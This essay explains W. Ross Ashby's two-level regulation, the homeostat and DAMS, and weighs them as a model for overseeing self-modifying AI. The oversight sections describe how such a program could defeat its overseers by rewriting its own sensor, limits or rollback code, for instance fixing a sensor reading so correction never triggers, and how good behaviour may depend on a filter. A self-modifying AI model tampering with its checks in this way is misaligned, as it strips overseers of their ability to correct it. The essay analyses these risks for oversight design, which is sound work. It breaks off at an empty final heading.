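# Ashby's two-level regulation as a design for overseeing self-modifying AI

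## Essential variables, two feedback loops and the oversight question

Two-level regulation uses two feedback loops. A fast loop produces behaviour, and a slow loop changes how the fast one works whenever some vital quantity leaves its limits. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1903–1972), a founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), developed the idea in the 1940s and 1950s to explain how a brain learns. Some artificial intelligence (AI) systems now alter their own programs while in use, and the people responsible for them cannot know in advance what the altered versions will be like. A slow loop that keeps a few quantities within limits might still keep such systems safe. Ashby did not propose his scheme for this purpose, so applying it to AI oversight is an analogy, and it may fail at several points.

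### Ashby and his problem

Ashby came to the subject as a doctor, having studied at Cambridge and at St Bartholomew's Hospital in London. According to ashby.info, an online archive of his papers, his posts included clinical psychiatrist for the London County Council (1930–36), research pathologist at St Andrew's Hospital (1936–47), Director of Research at Barnwood House Hospital in Gloucester (1947–59) and professor at the University of Illinois (1961–70). He began the theory privately, in a journal about organisation in the nervous system that he started in 1928. University of Illinois Archives' *W. Ross Ashby* describes the journal as relaxation from his everyday work. His first paper on the theory appeared in 1940. Asaro, in *An historical essay on cybernetics*, considers that paper the first to bring together the central concepts of cybernetics, although the field is usually dated from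 1943, when two American papers came out.

*Design for a Brain* (Ashby, 1952), which set out the theory at length, starts from two findings that some scientists thought incompatible. Ashby wrote that physiologists had shown how closely the brain resembles a machine, while psychologists had shown that animals behave in purposeful or adaptive ways. He wanted to show how a machine that obeys fixed laws could come to behave adaptively, without invoking a life force or explaining behavior by its later benefit.

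Ashby's recurring example was a kitten and a fire. A kitten that meets a fire for the first time may paw at it, sniff it, stalk it or walk almost into it. By the time it is grown, something in the animal has changed for the better, and it sits where the heat is moderate, moves nearer when the fire burns low, and jumps away if a hot coal falls out.

Humans have far too few genes to specify every connection between their neurons. Ashby put the numbers at about 50,000 genes and 10,000,000,000 neurons, and today's estimates, with fewer genes and more neurons, widen the gap. He concluded that the genes fix a few general rules and leave their application open, much as the rules of chess stay the same while the games differ.

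A designer cannot get the right behaviour by making each part "correct" on its own. Ashby imagined an engine-driver who closes the throttle by bending his elbow. If the driver crosses to the other side of the cab, the same movement opens it. His muscles and nerves have not changed, but the movement is now wrong because its correctness depends on the relation between the arm and the rest of the engine. The brain gets such relations right without anyone arranging them, and Ashby asked what sort of machine could do that.

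### One loop: the cat by the fire

The experienced cat's skin temperature affects where it sits, and where it sits affects its skin temperature. A circuit like this, in which an effect acts back on its own cause, is called feedback. The cat's feedback is also stable. If the fire flares up, the cat's skin warms, the cat retreats and its skin cools again. Ashby defined a system as stable within a region if it never leaves that region after starting anywhere inside it.

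Feedback does not guarantee stability. A thermostat with one component fitted backwards still has a feedback loop, but it heats a bath that is already too warm, and the error grows with each cycle. Stability is also a property of the whole system. Joining two stable systems can produce an unstable one, and joining two unstable systems can produce a stable one, so testing each part separately is not enough to establish that the whole is stable.

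Skin temperature is one of the cat's essential variables, the quantities that must stay within limits if the animal is to survive. Most quantities are not essential. Ashby gives the example that cutting a man's hair from 4 inches to 1 is trivial, while a fall in his systolic blood pressure from 120 mm of mercury to 30 is soon fatal. An experimenter can find the essential variables by disturbing each quantity and watching whether the disturbance fades or grows until the animal has turned into something very different. The limits can be narrow. Blood glucose, for example, should stay between about 0.06 and 0.18 per cent, and at least five bodily processes act to keep it there. For Ashby, the species determines both the list of essential variables and their limits.

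Ashby therefore defined adaptive behaviour as behaviour that keeps the essential variables within their limits. He applied this definition to houses and motor-cars as well as to shivering and sweating, but had some doubt about how broadly it applied. He found it hard to say whether the Roman soldier who killed Archimedes was better adapted than Archimedes, and said that he was dealing primarily with simpler creatures.

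A parameter is a setting, such as the length of a pendulum's string, that stays constant while the loop runs and determines how it behaves. Ashby recorded a pendulum's swing at 40 cm and again at 60 cm, and it followed a different path from the same starting state. For the cat, the parameters are whatever in its nervous system determines how warm it must get before it moves, and whether it then moves away from the heat or closer to it. The kitten's settings are wrong. However many times it approaches and gets burned, the loop will go on producing the same sort of behaviour until the settings change.

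### Two loops

Ashby's solution was to let the essential variable change the settings. For the kitten the scheme looks like this:

- Fast loop, running all the time: kitten's movements → heat reaching the kitten → kitten's movements.
- Slow loop, running only when needed: skin temperature outside its limits → parameters jump to new values → kitten reacts to the fire in a new way.

Ashby used the term "step-function" for a part that keeps one value until a trigger makes it jump to another, and called the triggering condition a "critical state". For an electric fuse, the critical state is the current that blows it. He renamed these parts "step-mechanisms" in the book's second edition, from 1960. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Ultrastable System* quotes a passage from that edition describing a primary feedback between the organism and its environment, and another that works intermittently and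 much more slowly. The step-mechanisms change value "when and only when" the guarded variables pass outside given limits.

To state the rule exactly, in modern notation rather than Ashby's, let x be the state of the kitten and its surroundings, p the parameters, and e the skin temperature, with lower limit a and upper limit b.

- While a ≤ e ≤ b, p stays constant and the fast loop follows dx/dt = f(x, p).
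- When e leaves that range, p jumps to some other value p′, and the fast loop continues from wherever x has got to, now following f(x, p′).

The jumping stops at the first p that keeps e between a and b from then on. Ashby called a system of this kind ultrastable. In one of his worked diagrams, three successive settings carry the system out of bounds and the fourth holds. No planner is involved, because a setting is replaced if it leads to the trigger and otherwise persists. Everything else about the kitten's conduct towards fires can be revised, but the limits a and b stay fixed and always determine when revision happens.

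The rule stops at the first setting that works from the present state, which may not be the best one, and a larger disturbance may later restart the search.

The 1960 passage uses an automatic pilot to show the advantage of two loops over one. Connected properly, the device levels an aeroplane whenever it rolls. With the ailerons connected in reverse, it would increase the roll and keep doing so to the very end. The homeostat, the machine Ashby built to embody his theory, would make the same mistake at first, but only until the growing roll made its step-mechanisms start changing. At the first suitable value, it would bring the plane level. The example is persuasive about the principle, but it leaves out how far the plane rolls, and how many more bad settings the homeostat goes through, before it reaches a suitable one.

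### Second-order cybernetics is a different subject

Ashby's two-level scheme is distinct from "second-order cybernetics", though the two levels make them easy to confuse. Heinz von Foerster, a cybernetician at the University of Illinois, distinguished first-order from second-order cybernetics in 1974, according to *Second-order Cybernetics* (Scott, 2004). *Cybernetics of Cybernetics* (von Foerster, 1979) defines first-order cybernetics as the study of observed systems and second-order cybernetics as the study of observing systems. Von Foerster gave the example that when a man calls a painting obscene, we learn a lot about him and very little about the painting.

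A second-order study of the cat by the fire would therefore examine why the person watching the cat chose skin temperature as the variable that mattered. Both of Ashby's loops are in the system being observed, so adding more loops to that system would still leave the study first-order in von Foerster's sense.

The confusion is understandable. Ashby belonged to the same circle, and Scott lists him among the visiting scholars at von Foerster's Biological Computer Laboratory. The word "order" can also refer to the number of feedback loops. *Systems Theory in Design* (2020), a set of teaching slides by Dubberly Design Office, calls a single loop a "first-order system", so two loops would make a second-order one. Ashby himself described the stability of his system as being of a higher order. He also gave the observer a role by defining a system as a list of variables that the experimenter selects,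 but he did not make the experimenter his subject. Von Foerster's concern becomes relevant again when people design such systems, because somebody has to decide which quantities are vital.

### Self-modifying AI and four questions

Developers usually train an AI model, test it and release it, and its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) then stay fixed until the developers change them. A self-modifying AI changes its own weights, code, memory or learning procedure while in use. For example, the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent introduced in 2025, rewrites its own source code and tests the new versions on programming tasks.

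A safety test before release provides less evidence about a self-modifying AI after hundreds of edits than about the version tested. The overseers could try to list acceptable edits, but whether an edit is harmless depends on the rest of the program and on what the program is connected to. Under Ashby's scheme, they would instead set limits on a few quantities, perhaps the score on a fixed safety test or the share of actions that exceed the system's permissions. The system could change freely within those limits, and a slower process would alter its settings if it crossed them. That process has to be slower because a new version needs to run for a while before anyone can tell whether it stays within bounds, and a regulator that responded to every brief fluctuation would prevent the learning it was supposed to permit.

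Four questions help determine whether an arrangement has this form and whether it would protect anyone. They apply equally to a 1940s machine, an aircraft and an AI laboratory's safety policy.

1. Which variables and limits does the arrangement guard, and who set them? For the kitten, natural selection did the setting, and the variables are those that keep the kitten alive. An AI system has no such inheritance. People must choose, they may choose badly, and the safety at stake is mostly other people's. A system that guarded only its own continued running would fit Ashby's definition and be no comfort to its overseers.

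2. What senses those variables, and does it do so before harm occurs? The sensor is whatever tells the slow loop the state of an essential variable: a relay, a test score, a human report. Di Paolo (2006), in *A framework for adaptive behaviour*, a set of lecture slides on Ashby, found a hole here. If a variable is truly essential, how can it go out of bounds without causing death? And if the animal survives, in what sense was the variable essential? A partial reply is that the trigger need not sit at the fatal value. Heat hurts well before it kills, and a designer can likewise place the limit some way inside the danger line. But this only helps if the variable moves slowly enough for the slow loop to act within the margin, and if someone knows roughly where the danger line is.

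3. What does the slow loop change, and how does it choose? In Ashby's version it changes parameters and picks the next value without any foresight, which Asaro describes as a random search. Other designs might return to an earlier version known to be safe, or hand the decision to a person. The choice matters because the system has to live through every wrong setting on the way to a right one.

4. Can the fast loop alter the sensor, the limits or the slow loop? The kitten can move about the room, but it cannot change the temperature at which its skin burns or disconnect the nerves that report it. (A person with a local anaesthetic can do the second, which is one reason for care with anaesthetics.) Ashby could leave the matter there, since the body kept the two loops apart for him. With self-modifying software nothing keeps them apart unless someone builds the separation. The test that produces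 the score, the file that holds the limits and the code that restores an old version may all sit on a computer to which the program can write, and a program that edits its own learning procedure could come to edit those as well.

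## The homeostat: how Ashby's machine worked

Ashby worked out the ultrastable system on paper, then built one to check his reasoning. He called it the homeostat and described it in the magazine *Electronic Engineering* in 1948. *Design for a Brain* gives its wiring and the records of several runs, and argues that animals adapt in the same way.

### Four magnets and four switches

The homeostat had four identical units, each with a pivoted magnet on top that could swing to either side of a central position. The machine had to keep the four angles of deflection within limits. Each magnet carried a wire that dipped into a trough of water with an electrode at each end. The voltage in the water changed steadily along the trough, so the voltage on the wire depended on the magnet's position. A valve turned that voltage into an output current roughly proportional to the magnet's deflection.

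Each unit sent its current to the other three and could also feed it back to itself. The incoming currents ran through coils beside the magnet and pushed it with a force that depended on their sum. Each current first passed through a commutator, which set its direction, and a potentiometer, which set how much of it reached the coil. The 16 connections, four into each unit, therefore had 32 controls. These controls were the parameters, and the interacting magnets and currents were the fast loop.

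When an operator set the controls by hand, some settings brought the magnets to the centre and held them there. If someone then pushed a magnet aside, the units acted together to bring it back. Other settings produced a runaway, in which the magnets moved away from the centre at increasing speed.

To add a slow loop, Ashby gave each unit a stepping switch with 25 positions. Each position replaced the hand controls with a different set of preset values, which he took from a published table of random numbers. The four switches together gave 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations. When a magnet swung to about 45 degrees, its output current became strong enough to close a relay. The unit's switch then advanced one position every two or three seconds until the relay opened again.

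The slow loop does not detect which connection is at fault or what would correct it. *Mortal Computation* (2023), a paper on computers modelled on living things, makes this point about the parts that do the selecting, which contain no information about the processes they control. Goldstein, in *Principles of the self-organizing system*, an introduction to one of Ashby's later papers, adds that the machine had no innate tendency to reorganise itself; the randomised upper level did all the reorganising.

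### Fields and the principle of ultrastability

The state of the magnets is their four angles at one moment. If the parameters stay constant, each starting state leads through a definite succession of further states, which Ashby called a line of behaviour. A field is the set of these lines from every possible starting state, like a map with an arrow at each point showing which way water would flow. Changing a parameter changes the field. Ashby advised readers who found the idea unfamiliar to read "field" as "typical way of behaving".

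The homeostat is in a critical state when any magnet in use has reached about 45 degrees. These states form a square around the central position when two units are in use, and a cube when three are. A field is terminal if it does not lead the system to a critical state, so the slow loop does not change it.

Ashby's principle of ultrastability is that such a system selects among fields. It rejects any field that leads it to a critical state and retains the first that does not. If the critical states surround a region, the system retains fields that are stable within that region.

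A single magnet that feeds back only into itself shows the principle in its simplest form. Let x be the magnet's angle in radians, so that the limits are at ±π/4, or about ±0.79. The fast loop is then

dx/dt = ax, with the solution x(t) = x₀eᵃᵗ.

The parameter a combines the direction and strength of the connection. A deflection dies away if a is negative and grows if a is positive. The slow loop draws a new value of a between −1 and +1 whenever x is outside its limits.

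Suppose the magnet starts at 0.1 with a = +0.5. It reaches the limit after about 4.1 units of time, and the relay closes. If the next draw is +0.3, the magnet keeps moving outwards and the relay stays closed. If the draw after that is −0.6, the magnet swings back, the relay opens, and a stays at −0.6.

If each new field is stable with probability p, independently of the others, the search ends at the nth field with probability p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ and takes 1/p fields on average. A single magnet is stable when a is negative, as half its possible values are, so it needs two draws on average.

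The example also shows how little the relay detects. With a = −0.01 the magnet would take 230 units of time to fall to a tenth of its deflection, but the slow loop would keep that value just as it would keep −0.6. With a = +0.01 the magnet is unstable, but starting from 0.1 it would take more than 200 units to reach the limit, and the slow loop would keep the setting until then.

### When the principle keeps a bad field

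Ashby acknowledged that his statement of the principle was not rigorously true, because a field can be terminal without being stable. If almost every line in a field leads out of bounds, but the system happens to be on one that leads to rest, the slow loop will keep that field, and the next push will probably carry the system onto one of the bad lines. The system can also reject a field that contains a stable resting point, as it does in one of Ashby's diagrams, because the line from its current position leads further out.

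Ashby argues in his mathematical appendix that fragile fields are less likely to be retained and, if retained, less likely to last. A field's chance of being retained is proportional to the share of lines entering from the boundary that stay in bounds. Random disturbances then remove many of the fragile fields that were retained. If a field survives any one disturbance with probability k, it lasts for 1/(1 − k) disturbances on average. With k = 0.5 that is two disturbances, and with k = 0.99 it is a hundred. A machine that has run for a long time will therefore usually have a robust field.

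This result makes the principle more useful than it first appears. But the system removes each fragile field by going out of bounds again. That does not harm a magnet, while anything that can be harmed outside its limits is in most danger early on, when fragile fields are most common.

### The recorded trials

In the simplest trial, Ashby fed one unit back into itself through its stepping switch. When he pushed the magnet aside, it returned to the centre. He then reversed the connection between the unit's output and input, which turned a stabilising push into a destabilising one. The magnet moved away from the centre until it crossed its limit and triggered the switch, and the first new setting happened to be stable. When he reversed the connection a second time, three settings failed before the fourth proved stable. If half the settings are stable, three failures in a row will happen one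 time in eight, so neither result is surprising.

Next he joined two units so that each drove the other. An operator controlled the connection from unit 1 to unit 2 by hand, and the stepping switch controlled the return connection. When the operator reversed the first connection, the switch moved to a setting that reversed the second, and the two reversals cancelled out. A ring of three units gave the same result. Ashby compared this with a rat that has learned to turn right for food and must learn to turn left in a new maze.

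These trials show that a slow loop can correct a fault it has no information about, but the conditions were easy. In each reversal trial the stepping switch controlled a single connection, so there were 25 possible settings rather than 390,625, and the direction in which the connection pushed mattered most. The search takes far longer when many connections have to be right at once.

Ashby also tried a complication he had not thought of until he had finished the machine. With three units running stably, he joined two of the magnets with a light glass fibre so that they could only move together. The system became unstable, the switches stepped, and a new stable field appeared. When he gently lifted the fibre away, the system became unstable again because the new settings had depended on the tie.

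This trial gives better evidence of generality than the reversals do, because nobody had designed the machine to cope with the fibre. It also shows a hazard, because the slow loop finds settings that work with everything currently attached to the system, including things its operators may regard as temporary. By analogy, a self-modifying AI that settled into acceptable behaviour while a filter checked its outputs might not stay acceptable after its operators removed the filter.

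In another run, an operator reversed one connection from time to time, in effect giving the machine two alternating environments. The second setting it tried was stable in both, and the reversals then stopped triggering the switch. This result requires the changes to follow a pattern. In *Dynamics of the Cerebral Cortex Automatic Development of Equilibrium in Self-Organizing Systems*, Ashby (1947) had treated an environment that moves regularly among a finite set of forms as compatible with his theory. He wrote in a note that the whole paper became inapplicable if the environment reorganised itself irregularly.

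In the trial closest to human oversight, Ashby acted as the trainer. He wanted magnet 2 to move in the opposite direction whenever he pushed magnet 1. If it moved in the same direction, he forced magnet 3 past its limit, which made the switches step. He had to do this twice. Magnet 2 moved as he wanted on the third test and on the next two.

Ashby trained the machine by pushing a guarded variable out of bounds each time he saw a wrong response. He only had to recognise the wrong response. He did not tell the machine how to produce the right one, and he did not need to know how it did so. He pointed out that a trainer who follows such a rule is part of the system, like the sheet of glass that teaches a pike in an aquarium to stop charging at the minnows on the other side. The machine's good behaviour was only as reliable as his attention, because it would have kept the setting behind any wrong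 response he missed.

### The autopilot and the six factors

Ashby's main illustration of how an ultrastable system differs from an ordinary stable one was the autopilot with reversed ailerons. An ordinary system like the autopilot shows one field, good or bad, whereas the homeostat, to an observer watching only its magnets, shows a series of fields that ends with a stable one. Ashby granted that this difference disappears if the observer also counts the switch positions as variables, because the homeostat then has a single field that never changes, just as the autopilot does.

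Ashby concluded that an engineer has to connect an ordinary autopilot to the ailerons with care, but "could safely" connect an ultrastable one at random. He is right that the engineer need not know which way round the connection goes, but a random connection is safe only if at least one of the available settings levels the plane and the trigger to change settings comes early enough in the roll.

Even an early trigger may not be enough. Suppose the trigger is at 10 degrees of roll, a wrong setting doubles the roll every second, and the switch moves every two seconds. One wrong replacement takes the plane to 40 degrees, and a second takes it to 160, which is nearly upside down. One search in the homeostat's trials went through three wrong settings. Ashby's only reservations in the passage were that the homeostat was not well suited to the job and would need a gyroscope. Engineers later flew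 adaptive autopilots on aircraft including the X-15 rocket plane.

Ashby made a second claim for ultrastability, about how much a designer has to specify. To make an ordinary linear system of n variables stable, someone must adjust at least n parameters together, so a system with a thousand variables needs at least a thousand correct values. An ultrastable system of the same size, he argued, needs about six things:

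- The organism and its environment together form a system whose present state determines what it does next.
- The system is active.
- It has defined essential variables.
- It contains step-functions.
- The critical states of the step-functions are all similar.
- Those critical states stand in the right relation to the limits of the essential variables.

Ashby was thinking of heredity, since an animal's genes might be enough to specify a few rules that are repeated for every part. This is a convincing argument that a short description can generate a large adaptive system.

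The comparison is less convincing as a measure of effort. The thousand items are numerical values and the six are general requirements, so the two counts do not measure the same thing. The large system still needs a suitable combination of values, which under ultrastability it must find by trial and error. There are plenty of combinations to try. Ashby calculated that 35 two-valued step-functions could provide ten new fields a second for seventy years without repeating any. The difficulty is finding a good field among so many, and the time this takes grows steeply as more variables depend on one another.

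In a case like AI oversight, it is also easy to overlook that most of the work is in meeting two of the six requirements, defining the essential variables and placing the critical states well. Natural selection does this only for animals.

### Stentor and Mowrer's rat

Ashby's first biological example was *Stentor*, a single-celled pond animal that lives in a tube and draws in food on a current of water. The zoologist Herbert Spencer Jennings had released fine carmine grains into that current. At first the animal carried on as normal, then it bent to one side. If the grains kept coming, it briefly reversed the current to throw them off, and if that failed, it contracted into its tube for about half a minute. When it came out and met the grains again, it contracted at once instead of repeating the earlier steps. After ten or fifteen minutes of this, it broke loose and swam away.

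The immediate second contraction was important to Ashby's case because the grains were the same as before but the response was different, so something inside the animal must have changed. Ashby proposed that *Stentor* contains step-functions that alter its behaviour whenever an essential variable moves far from its usual value. Jennings had already seen that aimless changes can lead to adaptation if some process rejects the bad ones and keeps the good. He gave no physical reason why this should happen, and Ashby used ultrastability to provide one.

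Biologists long disputed Jennings's observations. A team failed to repeat them in 1967, but according to Scientific American it had used *Stentor coeruleus*, which strongly prefers to swim, instead of Jennings's more settled *Stentor roeselii*. Dexter, Prabakaran and Gunawardena filmed *S. roeselii* through a microscope and confirmed that it has a hierarchy of avoidance responses (*A Complex Hierarchy of Avoidance Behaviors in a Single-Cell Eukaryote*, 2019).

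That confirmation supports only part of Ashby's account. He defined trial and error as a process in which each new trial differs from the last but has no special relation to it. *Stentor*'s trials are related, because they follow a hierarchy. It generally tries bending, which takes little effort, before it gives up feeding or abandons its tube, and evolution has presumably done part of the searching in advance. Chance still plays some part, since Dexter and colleagues found that the choice between contracting and detaching resembled a fair coin toss. Biologists still find Ashby's scheme useful for organisms without brains. *Fungal Memory and Minimal Cognition* (2026) draws on it to explain how an organism can reorganise itself to stay within viable limits.

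Ashby's other main example was a rat that the psychologist O. H. Mowrer put in a box with an electrified metal floor. Pressing a pedal in the box stopped the shocks. The rat jumped, ran, squealed and bit at the floor until it eventually pressed the pedal. After the tenth trial, it usually went straight to the pedal when the shock began.

Ashby traced the feedback from the floor through the rat's skin, brain and muscles to the pedal, and back to the voltage on the floor. In his account, the excitation from the shock keeps changing settings in the brain until one of them makes the rat press the pedal when shocked. The settings come to suit the pedal's wiring, although the brain has no direct connection to it. The ten trials fit this account less well, because a homeostat goes from complete failure to complete success when it finds a terminal field, whereas animals usually improve gradually,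 as Ashby conceded.

Ashby nevertheless claimed that ultrastability was necessary as well as plausible. Suppose a drug slows a frog's heart in every test on one day and speeds it up in every test on the next. Some variable must have kept one value throughout the first day and another throughout the second, so it behaved as a step-function. The same reasoning applies to any animal that changes from one regular way of behaving to another.

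The inference is sound for a determinate system, but it proves less than it seems to, because Ashby counted anything that behaves as a step-function as one. It does not identify any mechanism in the brain, and Ashby admitted that direct evidence of step-functions in living organisms was "almost entirely lacking". It also depends on the assumption that the animal adapts by trial and error. Di Paolo treats step-functions as only one way essential variables might act on an organism's parameters.

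Ashby had to add a condition for animals that the homeostat had not needed. An organism's critical states must lie between the normal values of its essential variables and the extreme limits compatible with life, so that its settings change while it can still benefit. He thought natural selection could bring this about one mutation at a time, since even a single step-function that changed early enough might help an animal survive. Ashby could not test this condition on the homeostat, because nothing breaks when a magnet passes 45 degrees and the machine could continue after any number of wrong trials.

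### The four questions put to the homeostat

The homeostat regulates the deflections of four magnets, and Ashby set the limit at about 45 degrees when he built the relay circuit. The placement of the limits also sets the goal, and nothing in the mechanism favours one goal over another. Ashby noted that if the critical states moved from around one region to around another, the same system would start to seek the second region.

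The relay senses the essential variables through each unit's output current. It responds to a large deflection but misses a slow drift until the drift has become large. Whether it responds before harm occurs hardly matters in the homeostat, because the part that deflects is only a magnet.

Ashby also showed that changing the sensor can change the goal even if the limits stay the same. Suppose the slow loop keeps its input between 0 and 10, and the sensor converts an outside quantity A into the reading 5A − 20. The system will then hold A between 4 and 6. If someone changes the sensor to give 5A + 5, the system will instead hold A between −1 and 1.

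The slow loop changes the direction and strength of the connections into a unit. It does this by moving a switch to its next position, which sets new random values, and it keeps no record of which settings have worked before.

The fast loop cannot alter the sensor, the limits or the slow loop. The magnets can make a switch step by swinging too far, but they cannot move the relay's threshold, rewire the switch or replace the values on it. So when Ashby acted as trainer, the machine could stop his interventions only by settling on the response he wanted. A program that could rewrite its own sensor could instead stop them by changing the reading from 5A − 20 to a constant 5. The slow loop would then never act again, whatever happened to A.

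## Why blind search fails in larger systems

The homeostat had four magnets, and in its reported trials it found a stable setting within about four tries. A brain has billions of cells and has to cope with much more than a reversed wire. Ashby gave a chapter of *Design for a Brain* to the problems that appear as an ultrastable system grows. He had begun building a bigger machine, DAMS, before the book appeared, and hoped it would overcome these problems.

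### Where the homeostat fails

Ashby wrote that the designer of a calculating machine wants it to outdo the brain, whereas he wanted to copy the brain. He therefore considered the homeostat a better copy when it failed where animals fail, and he described four such failures. These failures are drawbacks in a safety device, because its builders don't want to reproduce an animal's weaknesses.

A badly placed critical state directs the slow loop toward the wrong goal, or leaves it inactive while an essential variable approaches its limit. Animals spit out strychnine because it is bitter, but they will swallow a tasteless poison. Ashby also cited a girl of seven, described by Boyd and Nie in a medical journal, who could not feel pain. When she was about a year old, her parents saw that her arm was crooked, and an X-ray showed a fracture and dislocation that she had never complained of. Several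 times her mother smelt burning flesh and found her leaning against the hot stove. Heat damaged her skin at the same temperature as anyone else's, and she could move away, but she had no pain signal to prompt her.

Sudden changes defeat the homeostat even if its critical states are well placed. Ashby imagined a relay that, when the magnets reached one arbitrary position, released a powerful spring that dragged them away from the centre. The homeostat would not avoid that position, because nothing on the way there would trigger its switches. A stalking cat exploits the same weakness by keeping the scene peaceful for its prey until the last moment, and anyone poisoning vermin does so by making the first dose lethal. For oversight, this is probably the worst of the four failures, because a limit placed well inside the danger line gives no warning when a variable jumps the whole margin at once.

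The delay between trials also has to be right. If the switch moves too soon, it replaces a good setting before the benefits appear, and if it moves too late, a bad setting has time to do damage. Two or three seconds suited the magnets. If a system's bad effects took months to appear, its overseer would have to wait months before judging each change.

The last of the four is difficulty with environments in which many variables affect one another. Ashby pointed out, citing intelligence tests, that people find such environments hard too.

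Ashby then turned to failures of the homeostat that animals do not share. It succeeds all at once or not at all, and it loses an old adaptation when it makes a new one, whereas a child can learn two times three without forgetting two times two. If the homeostat adapts to one environment, then to another, and then returns to the first, it has to search again from scratch.

### How long the search takes

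The most serious difficulty was how long the search took. In Ashby's words, "success at the millionth trial is equivalent to failure". The homeostat had once found a setting that was stable in two alternating environments, and he calculated what would happen with more environments.

Suppose that each field has a one-in-ten chance of being stable in any given environment, that these chances are independent, and that the system takes one second on average to find a field for one environment. A field stable in N environments then turns up once in 10ᴺ fields, and the average wait is

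t = (1/10) × 10ᴺ seconds.

Blind search takes 100 seconds for three environments but 10¹⁹ seconds for twenty, which is about 320 billion years, or more than twenty times the age of the universe. Faster hardware would help little, because a machine a billion times faster would still need about 300 years, and adding nine more environments would bring the time back to 10¹⁹ seconds.

The average wait of 3.2 billion centuries depends heavily on the assumption that a single field must suit twenty unrelated environments. If the environments resemble one another, so that a field which suits the first has an even chance of suiting each further one, the average wait falls to about six days. Ashby later called such regularity "constraint", and wrote in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (Ashby, 1956) that learning is worthwhile only when the environment shows it. Most real situations presumably fall between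 these two cases, and nobody can say how long a search will take without knowing how much the environments have in common.

Ashby made a second calculation to show what difference the internal connections make. He took N variables, each with a probability p of becoming stable in any second, and compared three arrangements. His example used 1,000 variables and p = ½.

| How the variables become stable | Average time | Value for N = 1,000, p = ½ | Ashby's printed value |
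|---|---|---|---|
| All in the same second | 1/pᴺ | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ seconds, about 3 × 10²⁹¹ centuries | about 3 × 10²⁹¹ centuries |
| One after another | N/p | 2,000 seconds, about 33 minutes | about 8 minutes |
| Separately, side by side | of the order of 1/p | 2 seconds for a typical variable | about half a second |

The two smaller printed values do not follow from the formulas. Eight minutes is roughly 500 seconds, or 1,000 × ½, and half a second is p itself, so Ashby seems to have multiplied by p where he should have divided. The corrected reprint of 1954 repeats the error. The third formula also underestimates the time a little, because the whole system has to wait for its slowest variable, which takes about 11 seconds when there are 1,000 variables.

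Ashby's everyday illustration contains another slip. An observer watches passing cars for number plates ending in 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. If ten consecutive cars must show the digits in order, about ten billion cars will have to pass. If other cars may come in between, Ashby put the number at about fifty, but it should be a hundred, because each digit takes ten cars on average.

None of this damages Ashby's argument, since the gap between half an hour and 10²⁹¹ centuries leaves plenty of room for error. He noted that crystals form in the same way. No visible crystal would ever form if all its molecules had to fall into place at the same instant, but each molecule can join regardless of what the others in the solution are doing.

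### Partly independent subsystems

The remedy is to divide the system. If each part is ultrastable and unconnected to the others, it can search for its own field and keep it while the others go on searching. The number of adapted parts rises gradually and never falls as long as nothing disturbs them, so success is no longer all-or-nothing and old adaptations aren't lost. Ashby gave the example of a sea anemone that the zoologist G. Parker fed from one side of its mouth with a mixture of meat and filter paper soaked in meat juice. After eight or ten trials that side rejected the paper, but the other side still accepted it and had to learn separately.

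Completely separate parts cannot coordinate. In chewing, for example, the tongue has to keep clear of the teeth as they meet. If separate systems ran the tongue and the jaw, each could be stable by its own standard and the animal would still bite its tongue. Ashby accepted that a set of wholly separate parts adapts quickly but cannot represent a complex organism.

Ashby looked for a compromise in variables that stay constant much of the time and change only in some conditions. He called these "part-functions". While such a variable is constant, it passes no change on to its neighbours, which cuts the system in two. When it starts to vary again, the halves rejoin. Ashby called a system multistable if it is built from ultrastable parts that join and separate like this. A learner-driver who tries to change gear, for example, may find the car heading for the pavement. A practised driver changes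 gear without disturbing the steering, although both actions still serve the same journey.

The compromise works only if the environment also divides into parts that interact little. *Adaptation in the multistable system*, a chapter in the later edition of *Design for a Brain*, distinguishes environments whose subsystems communicate a great deal from those whose subsystems communicate little. Ashby said he could dismiss the first kind briefly, and his theory is about the second.

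Even in a divided system, something has to direct each correction to the part that needs it. In *Volume 20 of W. Ross Ashby's Journal* (1956), Ashby noted that a system which corrects many reactions without distinguishing right ones from wrong ones will drift towards a fixed percentage of correct reactions, because the more it has right, the more likely a correction is to upset one of them. For example, suppose there are 100 reactions, half of each reaction's possible settings are right, and each correction gives one randomly chosen reaction a random setting. With 80 reactions right, a correction breaks a good one 40 per cent of the time and repairs a bad one 10 per cent of the time, so the number of right reactions tends to fall to about 50.

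According to an estimate in the same volume, separating r reactions simply by giving them room would take about r² places, which Ashby thought too wasteful. He concluded that the feedback had to be discriminating, and that this required a channel to bring it the necessary information.

### DAMS

Ashby's Dispersive and Multistable System (DAMS) was his attempt to build a multistable machine. An early entry on its design dates to 1950, according to *Neon*, a page of ashby.info's index to his journal. According to *Merging the Natural with the Artificial*, Malapi-Nelson's (2015) thesis on the history of cybernetics, Ashby wanted each part to isolate itself once it had adapted, while the rest kept searching. The homeostat's wires always conducted, so every unit affected the others all the time. DAMS linked its parts with neon tubes, which conduct only when the voltage across them passes a threshold.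 Below that threshold, a tube would act as the temporary barrier that the theory required.

Ashby could not predict how any proposed design would perform. He then decided that his own theory made such planning unnecessary and that he should "throw the design to the winds, join all at random, and trust". He was already complaining that the machine was hard to understand when it had ten valves (the vacuum tubes that amplified its signals), and it eventually had a hundred.

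Malapi-Nelson writes that Ashby watched DAMS for two years and that it behaved chaotically, without ever reaching stability by itself. This may be too harsh, since Ashby's own list of journal entries on the machine, reproduced in ashby.info's *Other Index 4*, includes notes on the number of its resting states and on habituation, the fading of its response to a repeated disturbance. But DAMS did not show the behavior he had built it to demonstrate. In one entry he attributes this to its size, calling it "too small to show multistability". He neglected the machine from March 1953 until August 1956, and a later entry reads "DAMS was built by an ignoramus".

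Size is probably not the only reason. Random wiring tends to connect everything to everything else, an arrangement Ashby had already ruled out by arithmetic. The neon tubes could interrupt some of the connections, but nothing made them break the ones that a task needed broken. By 1957 Ashby had reached a similar view, noting that states of equilibrium are generally "vanishingly few" in a random system and that a designer has to foster them specially.

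Ashby argued in the 1960 edition of *Design for a Brain* (quoted in Malapi-Nelson) that the extra regulation a large system needs must come from some process of selection, which in living things is Darwinian evolution. This is a reasonable answer for animals, but for a machine it means that somebody has to supply the divisions or run another long search to find them.

### The dispute at the Macy conference

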